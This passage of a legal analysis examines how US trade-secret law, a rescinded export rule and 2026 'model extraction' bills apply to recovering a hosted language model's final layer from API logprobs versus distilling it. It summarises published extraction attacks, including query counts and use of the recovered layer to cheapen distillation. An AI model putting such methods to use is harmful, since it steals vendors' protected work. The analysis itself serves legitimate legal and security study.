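Signatories also have to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The law firm BCLP gives the deadline as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A breach doesn't need to injure anyone, so breaking in and copying a complete set of weights would be an obvious example. It is doubtful that calculating parameters from the API's responses would count, since the API worked as intended and nobody got past a security measure.

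"Model theft" is better read as excluding distillation, though this is open to argument, particularly since American politicians now call distillation "theft". The commitment ends once the parameters are public, which makes sense only if it exists to protect the parameters. Publishing them doesn't make a model's behaviour any harder to imitate, so a commitment against distillation would have no reason to end at that point.

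### The export rule of January 2025

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports of sensitive technology, added the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models" to the items it controls. The rule, summarised in the bureau's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, could have applied directly to an outsider who recovered such weights through an API, because export rules bind anyone who sends a controlled item abroad, not only the company that made it.

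Under that rule, an official could have argued that an American who posted the layer online was exporting weights without a licence. The poster would have replied that *W* · *G* is not the vendor's stored matrix and that a single layer is not "the weights" of a model.

Treating the calculation as an export of weights also raises a practical problem. If logprobs sent abroad count as an export of the last layer, the vendor exports part of its own model every time it answers a foreign customer, and the bureau is very unlikely to have meant to require a licence for that. A control on weights wouldn't cover distillation either.

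Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025, but that month the bureau told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule, so no one had to test these arguments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) adds that the bureau promised to formally rescind the rule and replace it.

### Two bills on "model extraction"

In 2026, attention in Washington moved from the theft of weights to distillation. In February, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said others had distilled their models without permission. Lawfare reports that Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Lawfare also uses both "distillation attacks" and "model extraction attacks" to mean training a model on another model's outputs. Since "model extraction" can also mean parameter recovery, a bill that uses the phrase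 could cover more than its sponsors intended.

Two bills define the phrase. Representatives Huizenga and Moolenaar introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) on 15 April. Four senators followed on 5 August with the U.S. Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026), or BLADE Act. The definitions are nearly the same. An attack has three elements:

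- Someone extracts the "capabilities" of a closed-source model without authorisation.
- They do it to "replicate, develop, train, or improve" another AI model.
- They get around access controls, use false or unauthorised credentials, or break terms that specifically forbid using the model's outputs or interactions for that purpose.

A foreign company that distils Claude in breach of Anthropic's terms meets all three. Parameter recovery is a harder case, partly because neither bill defines "capabilities". In ordinary English, a capability is something a model can do, such as write code, so a matrix isn't one. But both bills open with a statement of Congress's views that refers to "model capabilities, such as model weights, model architectures, and other technical characteristics".

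An official applying the law would have good reason to follow that use of the word, even though it is odd and an opening statement doesn't have the force of a definition. On that reading, the bills cover the last layer and the hidden dimension, which is part of the architecture.

The outsider would more likely fall outside the second element, because publishing a layer isn't the same as using it to build a model. A rival that recovered the layer to make distillation cheaper would easily meet it.

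Officials could infer the purpose from circumstances such as the volume and pattern of the queries, the use of several accounts, and whether the activity coincided with the development of another model. Millions of queries that each put a large bias on a few tokens would look suspicious. Having used only one account and having no model in development would help the outsider's case.

The third element's clause about terms requires a ban on using outputs or interactions to develop another model, so a contractual ban on reverse engineering doesn't satisfy it by itself. The big vendors' bans on building competing models probably do, at least when the other model competes with theirs. An official might also treat a ban on reverse engineering as a "contractual" access control, or the limit on logprobs as a technical one.

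The House definition applies only if "such querying" breaks a rule, while the Senate's applies only if "such extraction" does. The House bill therefore seems to cover only people who query the model. The Senate bill could also cover someone who hacks into a vendor's servers and copies the weights to build another model.

### Who would face sanctions

Both bills apply only to foreigners. The Senate bill treats anyone located in the United States as a US person, so it would not have applied to Finlayson and colleagues when they measured gpt-3.5-turbo from California. A researcher in Zurich would have less protection. Both bills target people and companies from China and Russia in particular, but cover any foreign person who carries out a model extraction attack.

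The Commerce Department would publish a list of attackers. It could also put them on the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may supply to them. Under the House bill, a committee of agencies would vote on each addition, and the president could freeze an attacker's US assets. The Senate bill would make both penalties mandatory, though the president could waive them in the national interest. Neither bill expressly lets vendors sue.

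IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a memo from a think tank that wants stronger action, criticizes the House bill for not making model extraction trade-secret theft. It proposes a clause under which foreign entities that the government identifies as attackers "are deemed" to have engaged in activity connected to significant trade-secret theft. The clause would allow sanctions under a 2022 law and let the government treat a foreign company as a trade-secret thief without a court deciding whether its extraction was lawful reverse engineering.

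The Center for Data Innovation (2026), another think tank, supports legislation but thinks the House definition is too broad because it relies so heavily on terms of service. This criticism is fair, because a vendor can rewrite its terms whenever it likes, and under these bills a change could determine whether a foreign customer faces sanctions.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its bill 43–0 in April, and in June Huizenga offered the same definition again in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 1 December lawmakers were circulating parts of the BLADE Act as possible additions to the annual defence bill. Neither bill is law.

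### Other federal texts

The White House has issued two relevant memoranda. In the first, from April, its science office accuses foreign entities of campaigns that "extract capabilities from American AI models" and of using jailbreaks to "expose proprietary information", as quoted by Lawfare. The memorandum also recognises legitimate uses of distillation, according to the IAPS memo.

The second is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which tells defence, energy and intelligence officials to help companies protect their technology, "including from malicious distillation attacks". It defines "robustness" and "steerability" but not distillation or weights, and it creates no rights a vendor could enforce.

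Congress has passed one provision that names model weights. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC For AI?* (2026) explains that the defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys, including its source code and model weights. The Pentagon will decide whether contractors must guard against extraction through an API.

A Senate bill from September, S. 5601, would go further. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), large AI suppliers would have to tell the Pentagon how they prevent theft of their weights and report known or suspected "material incidents" such as unauthorised access, theft or exfiltration. The article mentions no requirement that anyone be injured, so a supplier that found its model's last layer online would have more reason to report it than under the state laws.

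Two more bills are about distillation. A one-page summary from Senator Schiff's office, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), describes the threat as "bombarding a U.S. model with prompts to clone its capabilities". The AI Cyber Defense Act, which two House members introduced in October, would let the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the AI industry define distillation, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. Companies with models to protect would then help decide whether calculating a layer of a model counts as distillation.

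| Federal text | What it refers to | Published last layer | Distilled copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| House and Senate extraction bills | Capabilities, with weights and architecture as examples | Only if a foreigner extracted it to build or improve another model | Covered if a foreigner broke the vendor's rules |
| April memorandum | Capabilities and proprietary information | Possibly, as proprietary information | Covered |
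| NSPM-11 | "Malicious distillation attacks", undefined | Silent | Covered if malicious |
| 2026 defence act | Weights of AI that the Pentagon buys | Depends on the framework | Depends on the framework |
| S. 5601 | Theft, exfiltration and unauthorised access | Possibly reportable | Probably not reportable |
| Schiff bill, as summarised | Cloning capabilities | Silent | Covered |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | Distillation attacks, for NIST and industry to define | Undecided | Covered |

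## The argument that recovery and imitation differ in law

Contract, copyright and computer-access law mostly treat parameter recovery and imitation alike, or draw the line between them in odd places. Trade-secret law offers a more direct argument for treating them differently:

1. Trade-secret law protects information, not the function a product performs.
2. In a hosted model, the protected information is the parameters.
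3. Recovery obtains the parameters.
4. Imitation obtains only the function.
5. Recovery therefore acquires the trade secret, and imitation does not.

No court has ruled on this argument. Each premise has some support, but the conclusion decides fewer cases than one might expect.

### Does the law protect information or function?

The best authority for the first premise is *Silvaco Data Systems v. Intel* (2010), from the California Court of Appeal. Silvaco kept the source code of its circuit-design software secret. It had accused a competitor of building a program with stolen code, and Intel bought that program from the competitor. Silvaco then sued Intel, arguing that the compiled program held the same information as the source code, so running it meant using the secret.

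According to Sunstein's *overzealous trade secret plaintiff gets his just desserts*, the claim failed because Silvaco had admitted that the compiled program could not reveal the source code to Intel. The court compared Intel to someone who eats a pie baked from a stolen recipe, which only the baker has used. Similarly, a customer who reads a chatbot's answers benefits from its weights without learning them. Jiyun Cameron Lee's *Ideas Are Protectable As Trade Secrets* quotes the court's statement that trade-secret law "does not protect ideas as such".

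*Altavion v. Konica Minolta* (2014) limits that statement. Under a non-disclosure agreement, Altavion had told a Konica Minolta research company about a barcode that could show whether someone had altered a document. The company then filed 24 US patent applications for the technology. The company argued that a mere concept could not be a trade secret, but the Court of Appeal held that an idea can qualify if its owner keeps it secret, as Orrick's *It's the Real Deal* (2014) reports.

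A new ability in an unreleased model might therefore be a protected idea. Once the model is on sale, the vendor reveals it to every customer, so the first premise holds for models that people can query.

### Are the parameters the secret?

Customers pay for what a model can do. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (Hasan and Vassilev, 2026) points out that two networks can behave similarly and have very different weights. One could therefore argue that the secret is the capability, and that the weights are only one way of encoding it.

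The Beck Reed Riden article on Mondaq quotes a version of this theory, in which the secret is "the aggregate of learned representations" that the vendor paid to develop. Legal Layer, in *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?*, similarly defines the secret as the model's learned behaviour and weights, and says a distiller extracts it through the model's outputs.

If a court accepted this, the argument would count against recovery's critics, because imitation would take more of the secret than recovery does. The last layer of a large model contains little of what the model has learned, while a good student model reproduces much of it.

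But information can be valuable because of the result it produces, even if that result isn't the secret. A pie recipe is valuable because people like the pie, and the recipe is still the secret even if other recipes make an equally good pie.

The broader theory also faces a procedural obstacle, which makes the parameters a better candidate for the trade secret. A plaintiff in California must identify its secret "with reasonable particularity" before it can demand the defendant's documents. Justice Simons (2014), in *Altavion, Inc. v. Konica Minolta System Laboratory, Inc.*, repeats an older requirement that the description let the defendant see at least the secret's boundaries. A vendor can meet this requirement for its parameters by giving the court the weight file under seal. It would have trouble doing so for learned representations, since the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have both said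 that they don't fully understand how their models work, as Mondaq's *The Black Box Problem In AI Trade Secret Litigation* points out.

### What does recovery obtain?

The third premise is true of the small logistic regressions that Tramèr and colleagues recovered in 2016. From a commercial language model, researchers have recovered only the last layer, multiplied by an unknown matrix *G*.

Someone can use the layer without knowing *G*. In *Clone What You Can’t Steal*, Gharami, Aluvihare and colleagues (2025) recovered the last layer of distilGPT-2, an open model with 81 million parameters, still transformed by *G*. They kept that layer fixed in a new model and trained the remaining layers to imitate the original. Those layers could adapt to the transformed matrix during training, so nobody had to work out *G*.

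The copy with six layers, the same number as the original, had a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) 7.31% higher than the original's. The experiment assumed an API that returns more unrounded logits per prompt than the model has hidden dimensions, which is far more than vendors offer. The copies in the main comparison all used the recovered layer, so the results don't show how much that layer helped.

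The size of the recovered part is a more serious problem for the vendor. In *Yield Dynamics v. TEA Systems* (2007), a company that made software for chip manufacturing sued a former employee over eight segments of source code. The California Court of Appeal held that the segments lacked the independent value a trade secret needs, according to Proskauer's *Yield Dynamics, Inc. v. TEA Systems Corp* (2007). A court could say the same of a layer that can't run on its own, unless the vendor proves that a rival has some use for it.

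### Does imitation obtain only the function?

Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* states the fourth premise almost exactly when it says that distillation doesn't extract weights or replicate a model's architecture, and that it studies behaviour rather than internal design. This is true when someone trains a student model on ordinary text replies, because nobody knows how to calculate a production model's weights from them.

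The argument is less clearly right when the student learns from probabilities. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, explains that distillation traditionally meant training on the teacher's probabilities for all possible outputs. Suppose a distiller wants a student to match the four-token model from earlier sections on prompts A and B, and records the logits (2, 1, 3, 1) and (1, 3, 4, −2) as training targets. Someone recovering the last layer records the same eight numbers and writes the two lists side by side, which gives *W* · *G*.

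With a real model, the distiller would need full outputs for at least as many prompts as the model has hidden dimensions, which is only a few thousand. Distillation normally uses many more prompts than that.

*Silvaco* doesn't settle whether this distiller has acquired the layer. Intel won because its compiled program could not give it knowledge of the source code, but anyone with a table of full outputs can recover the last layer by running a standard matrix routine on it. The distiller could answer that they never ran the routine and so learned nothing about the layer. The vendor might reply that a thief who takes a sealed envelope has acquired the secret inside before opening it.

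Sokhansanj considers a trade-secret claim over distillation, as the labs have described it, very unlikely to succeed, but says the case would be different if distillers could obtain "token-level probability distributions", hidden reasoning or records of an agent's work.

A perfect student model would contain an equivalent of the layer even if no one had calculated it, but real students are far less accurate. The fourth premise is therefore safe for imitation from text but doubtful for imitation from full probabilities.

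### Why acquiring the secret is not enough

Even if recovery acquires a trade secret, the customer is liable only if they used improper means. Whether the means were improper doesn't depend on how exact the result is, because the same account and queries can produce an exact matrix or a rough imitation.

Also, only people who succeed in learning a secret need the exemption for reverse engineering, so a rule against exact results would work against the exemption's purpose. Under such a rule, a chemist who tested a product and worked out its formula to within 1% would be safe, but a better chemist who found the exact formula would be liable.

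The difference between recovery and imitation therefore matters mainly when the means are improper:

| | Proper means | Improper means, such as a false identity |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery | No misappropriation | Misappropriation, if the parameters are secret |
| Imitation from text | No misappropriation | No secret acquired, though other claims may succeed |

A court that treated learned behaviour as the trade secret would find misappropriation in both cases in the right-hand column. Hrdy thinks courts may compare distillation to scraping and treat it as misappropriation on that basis.

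### The case that recovery is the worse wrong

Someone who recovers a layer has the vendor's own work and can publish it, after which the vendor can't make it secret again. An imitator has to design and train another model, may improve on the original, and leaves the vendor's weights as secret as before. It makes sense for the law to treat recovery more severely.

Google's 2023 bug-bounty criteria make this distinction by accepting exact extraction of a confidential model and excluding imprecise extraction. Sokhansanj argues that distillation isn't theft, which supports lenient treatment of imitation, but doesn't propose a special rule for recovery. Sokhansanj worries that new rights over model outputs would let leading labs learn from everyone else while stopping others from learning from them. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) made a similar distinction in copyright, suggesting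 that a model rebuilt through an API might not infringe if its implementation differed.

The weakness of this view is that trade-secret law doesn't hold people liable for getting an exact answer with little work. In *Fanberg*, for example, the locksmiths recovered exact key codes and won.

### The case for one rule

Jyh-An Lee writes in *The Law of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) that the legal stakes depend on how someone accessed the teacher model and what limits governed that access. In Bloomberg Government's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025), intellectual-property lawyer Fabio Marino made a similar point about extracting hidden prompts. He said that if a user has legitimate access to an AI tool and asks it the right questions, the argument would be that there is no misappropriation.

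The identical files in the four-token example are the best support for this view. A court could treat their owners differently only by considering what each meant to do with the numbers, but the definition of improper means concerns how each owner got them.

People who favour a single rule disagree about what it should be. According to Rutgers, Hrdy argues that the federal Act makes reverse engineering lawful and overrides any state law that treats it as misappropriation. That would protect both recovery and imitation, and override Texas's rule that a contract can make reverse engineering improper. A vendor could answer that, under section 1838, the same chapter does not displace state remedies for misappropriation. That makes Hrdy's argument harder to win, but doesn't settle whether lawful reverse engineering is misappropriation.

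Legal Layer would deny protection in both cases. It argues that the exemption covers only a product held without restrictions, so a customer who accepts a ban and knowingly breaks it loses the exemption. It gives weight to the objection that this is only a contract claim presented as a trade-secret claim, and accepts that a court could decide a case of legitimate access on contract alone. That concession gives up much of the trade-secret claim against an ordinary paying customer.

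If the same rule about means applies to both recovery and imitation, the vendor must still prove that the defendant acquired a secret. A customer who used a false identity to recover a layer of a model could therefore be liable for misappropriation even if one who used a false identity to collect text was not.

### The case that imitation does more harm

*Learning or Extraction?* (Tiwari, 2026) describes a competitor that pays for API access, respects the rate limits and still extracts what makes a rival's model worth a billion dollars. The AI companies make the same complaint. Anthropic, quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, says competitors can acquire capabilities "in a fraction of the time, and at a fraction of the cost" of developing them, and OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of free-riding.

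Opinions about imitation were calmer in 2023, when *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* called it "a moderate concern for companies". But no published recovery has yielded anything as valuable as a working competitor to a current commercial model.

The law is nevertheless harder to apply to imitation than to recovery. Guan, in *Towards a Balanced Legal Framework of AI Distillation*, describes trade-secret doctrine as "punctured by the reverse-engineering safe harbor". From a UK and EU perspective, *You wouldn’t steal a car or clone Claude* calls it a bit of a stretch to treat outputs as secret when thousands of users can get them.

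How much harm distillation does is still disputed. Sokhansanj notes that Anthropic attributed far fewer exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek (150,000) than to Moonshot (3.4 million) or MiniMax (13 million), yet DeepSeek's models are among China's most powerful. This is weak evidence that distillation matters little, because it covers only three companies and one vendor's logs, but it is a good reason to study the harm before creating new rights.

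Tiwari wants Congress to extend "improper means" to systematic, large-scale extraction through authorised access when the aim is to replicate a competitor's model. The change would not cover legitimate research, interoperability testing or competitive benchmarking. Unlike the two model-extraction bills in Congress, it would apply to American companies.

The proposal would call the means improper, but that wouldn't create a secret. Tiwari accepts that API outputs aren't secret, so Congress would also have to specify what the imitator had acquired. In some cases, the proposed law would produce the opposite result from the numbered argument. It would cover a company that distilled a rival's model from text, but not one that recovered the rival's hidden dimension without planning to build a replica.

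### Four hard cases

If someone recovered every layer of a model, the vendor would lose as much as if someone had copied the weight files, and nobody could object that the result was only a fragment. If recovering one layer by calculation were lawful reverse engineering, recovering all of them would be lawful by the same logic. A court would probably be tempted to find the means improper anyway, and *Compulife* contains some language that would support that finding.

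This is still hypothetical for production language models. Hasan and Vassilev used 8,193 queries to recover the directions of the weights entering a feed-forward block in small image transformers. Ignoring the weights' signs and order, the average match was above 0.91, where 1 is perfect. But they had direct access to the block, which an ordinary API doesn't allow. They suggest that such access might exist where a company runs parts of a model as separate modules.

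If a company independently trains a model and ends up with a matrix equivalent to a rival's, it has the same information as the rival but isn't liable, because the federal Act permits independent derivation. Such a match is extremely unlikely to happen by chance in a matrix with millions of entries. A more plausible innocent explanation is that both companies started from the same open model and left its last layer unchanged, in which case the layer was never secret.

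**A rival could use a recovered layer only to speed up distillation.** Gharami and colleagues built the layer into their student model, but a rival could use it to fill in missing logprobs cheaply, as Finlayson and colleagues describe, and then train a student that doesn't contain it. If the rival recovered the layer by improper means, both approaches would probably count as using the trade secret, but only building the layer into the student leaves it in the finished product.

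Under *Silvaco*, customers who only query either student wouldn't be using the vendor's secret. Someone who downloaded the first student's weights would have the layer, and could be liable if they knew or had reason to know how the rival got it.

Recovery and imitation differ most clearly when a rival uses the hidden dimension to guess a vendor's costs, because recovery gives the exact number and training a student model on text doesn't. A bare fact can be a trade secret under *Silvaco*, which defines a secret as information its owner can disclose or withhold. But the number's low value would still be an obstacle to the vendor's claim.

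### Proving the claim

A vendor that alleged recovery of a layer could test its claim unusually well. It could give the court its own matrix, obtain the defendant's, and calculate the *G* that brings the two closest together. For ada, each column of *W* gives about 50,000 equations for 1,024 unknowns, so a close match could hardly be a coincidence. If the defendant sold a model whose API returned enough logprobs, the vendor could recover that model's last layer and compare it before suing, though this might breach the defendant's terms.

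The same test doesn't work for a hidden dimension, because many models have the same one. The vendor would need logs of suspicious queries or documents showing how the defendant got the number. In either case, it would also have to prove that the information was secret and valuable at the time, and that the defendant got it by improper means.

In an imitation case, the vendor would have to show that its models' outputs ended up in training data. Its logs may show what the defendant asked but not how the defendant used the answers. The Beck Reed Riden article describes a hypothetical defendant that says it used the answers only to check its own model. Elon Musk testified in 2026 that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, and described using other AIs to validate one's own as standard practice.

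Courts do accept indirect evidence at an early stage. *The Black Box Problem In AI Trade Secret Litigation* gives two examples:

- In *Autodesk v. ZWCAD* (2015), the defendant's software allegedly had the same odd bugs as Autodesk's.
- In *WeRide v. Huang* (2019), a competitor demonstrated advanced self-driving abilities ten weeks after a former WeRide employee's last day. WeRide's expert said that independent development in that time was impossible.

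A student model that repeated its teacher's peculiar mistakes would be similar but weaker evidence, because a model trained on public web pages can also pick up another model's published answers. In a distillation case, the vendor would at least start with more than xAI had against OpenAI, because the vendor's own logs could show who received the outputs. According to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*, the judge found that xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used its confidential information.

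A vendor suing under Tiwari's proposed law would have to prove the purpose of the queries. Tiwari thinks their volume and pattern would help distinguish extraction from ordinary use. But large customers also send many systematic queries, so the vendor would probably also need the defendant's internal documents.

### Putting a price on the loss

Altavion won $1 million in damages, plus interest and about $3.3 million in attorney fees. Yield Dynamics won nothing, partly because it failed to prove any loss, any unjust gain by the defendants, or what a reasonable royalty would have been. A vendor suing over a recovered final layer could easily end up in Yield Dynamics' position. Training produces all the layers together, so the final layer has no separate cost, and a court can't infer its share of the model's value from its share of the parameters.

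If a rival used the layer to speed up distillation, the vendor could claim the query fees the rival avoided. Knowing the layer saves about 12 cents per further full output, or $120,000 for a million outputs, by Finlayson and colleagues' estimates for a model like gpt-3.5-turbo. The vendor would have to show that the rival would have paid for those queries, and the rival would say it would have trained on text instead.

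Imitation could justify a much larger claim. The Beck Reed Riden article contrasts a reported cost of more than $2 billion for developing GPT-5 with about $6 million in marginal training compute for DeepSeek's R1. OpenAI alleges that R1 was partly distilled from its models' outputs. The difference between the two figures doesn't measure damages, because the smaller one leaves out research, staff and earlier experiments, and the models aren't the same product. A vendor would have to show how much of the rival's saving came from the vendor's outputs rather than the rival's own engineering.
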